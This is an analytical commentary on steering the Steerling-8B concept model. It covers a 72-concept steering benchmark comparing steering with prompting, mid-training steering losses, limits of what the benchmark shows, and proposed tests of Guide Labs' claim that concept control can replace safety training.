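A model with a vector for each concept should be easy to steer. Madsen and colleagues make Steerling-8B write about a concept by adding that concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers. They tested this on 72 random concepts with a fixed opening text. A language model scored each continuation from 0 to 2 on how clearly the concept appeared, and again on writing quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, so a method can't score well by producing incoherent text full of words related to the concept.

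For comparison, the researchers only described the concept in the prompt. The mid-training trial in the table used 10 billion tokens, and the full run used 150 billion.

| Version and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
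| Mid-training trial, steered | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Same trial with steering losses, steered | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Full mid-training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, steering made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but the writing was much worse. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering. The researchers concluded that the model could not respond well to added vectors because it had not been trained with them.

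They therefore added two steering losses in mid-training. While a concept's vector is being added, the first loss rewards the model for predicting that the concept is present, and the second rewards it for giving more probability to words typical of the concept. The second loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69 as the total probability of these words rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Both losses require labels for individual tokens, and the researchers prepared about 400 million labeled tokens.

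In the trial, the steering losses raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189 and changed the results on five ordinary benchmarks by at most 1.6 points in either direction. Learning to respond to steering therefore reduced the model's capability little, if at all. The rest of the improvement over the pretrained model came from mid-training.

The trial with steering losses scored higher than prompting, but the full mid-trained model scored 1.148, slightly below prompting's 1.156. The prompting score comes from the pretrained model, and mid-training may also have made the model better at following prompts, so the comparison doesn't establish that steering is now the better method. Steering is stronger than prompting on presence of the concept and weaker on quality.

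The benchmark also largely doesn't test how legible the concepts are. The exact breakdown of a token's score predicts what happens when somebody changes a concept value just before the output layer. Steering adds the vector in earlier layers, and later layers can transform it in ways that the breakdown doesn't predict. A high benchmark score is useful evidence that the vector tends to produce text about the concept, but it doesn't show that the size of the effect matches the model's own explanation.

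In its release post, Guide Labs makes the larger claim that explicit control of concepts can replace thousands of examples used in safety training. A test on 72 random concepts is not enough to support this. Supporting it would require comparing concept control with ordinary safety training, including attempts to get harmful answers through the residual or the unlabelled concepts.

Guide Labs has released the model, so outside researchers could run some of the missing tests without training anything. They could delete the residual and the unlabelled concepts and measure how often the model still predicts the same token from the named concepts alone. They could also have people label a sample of passages, replace the predicted concept values with those labels, and check whether the token predictions improve.
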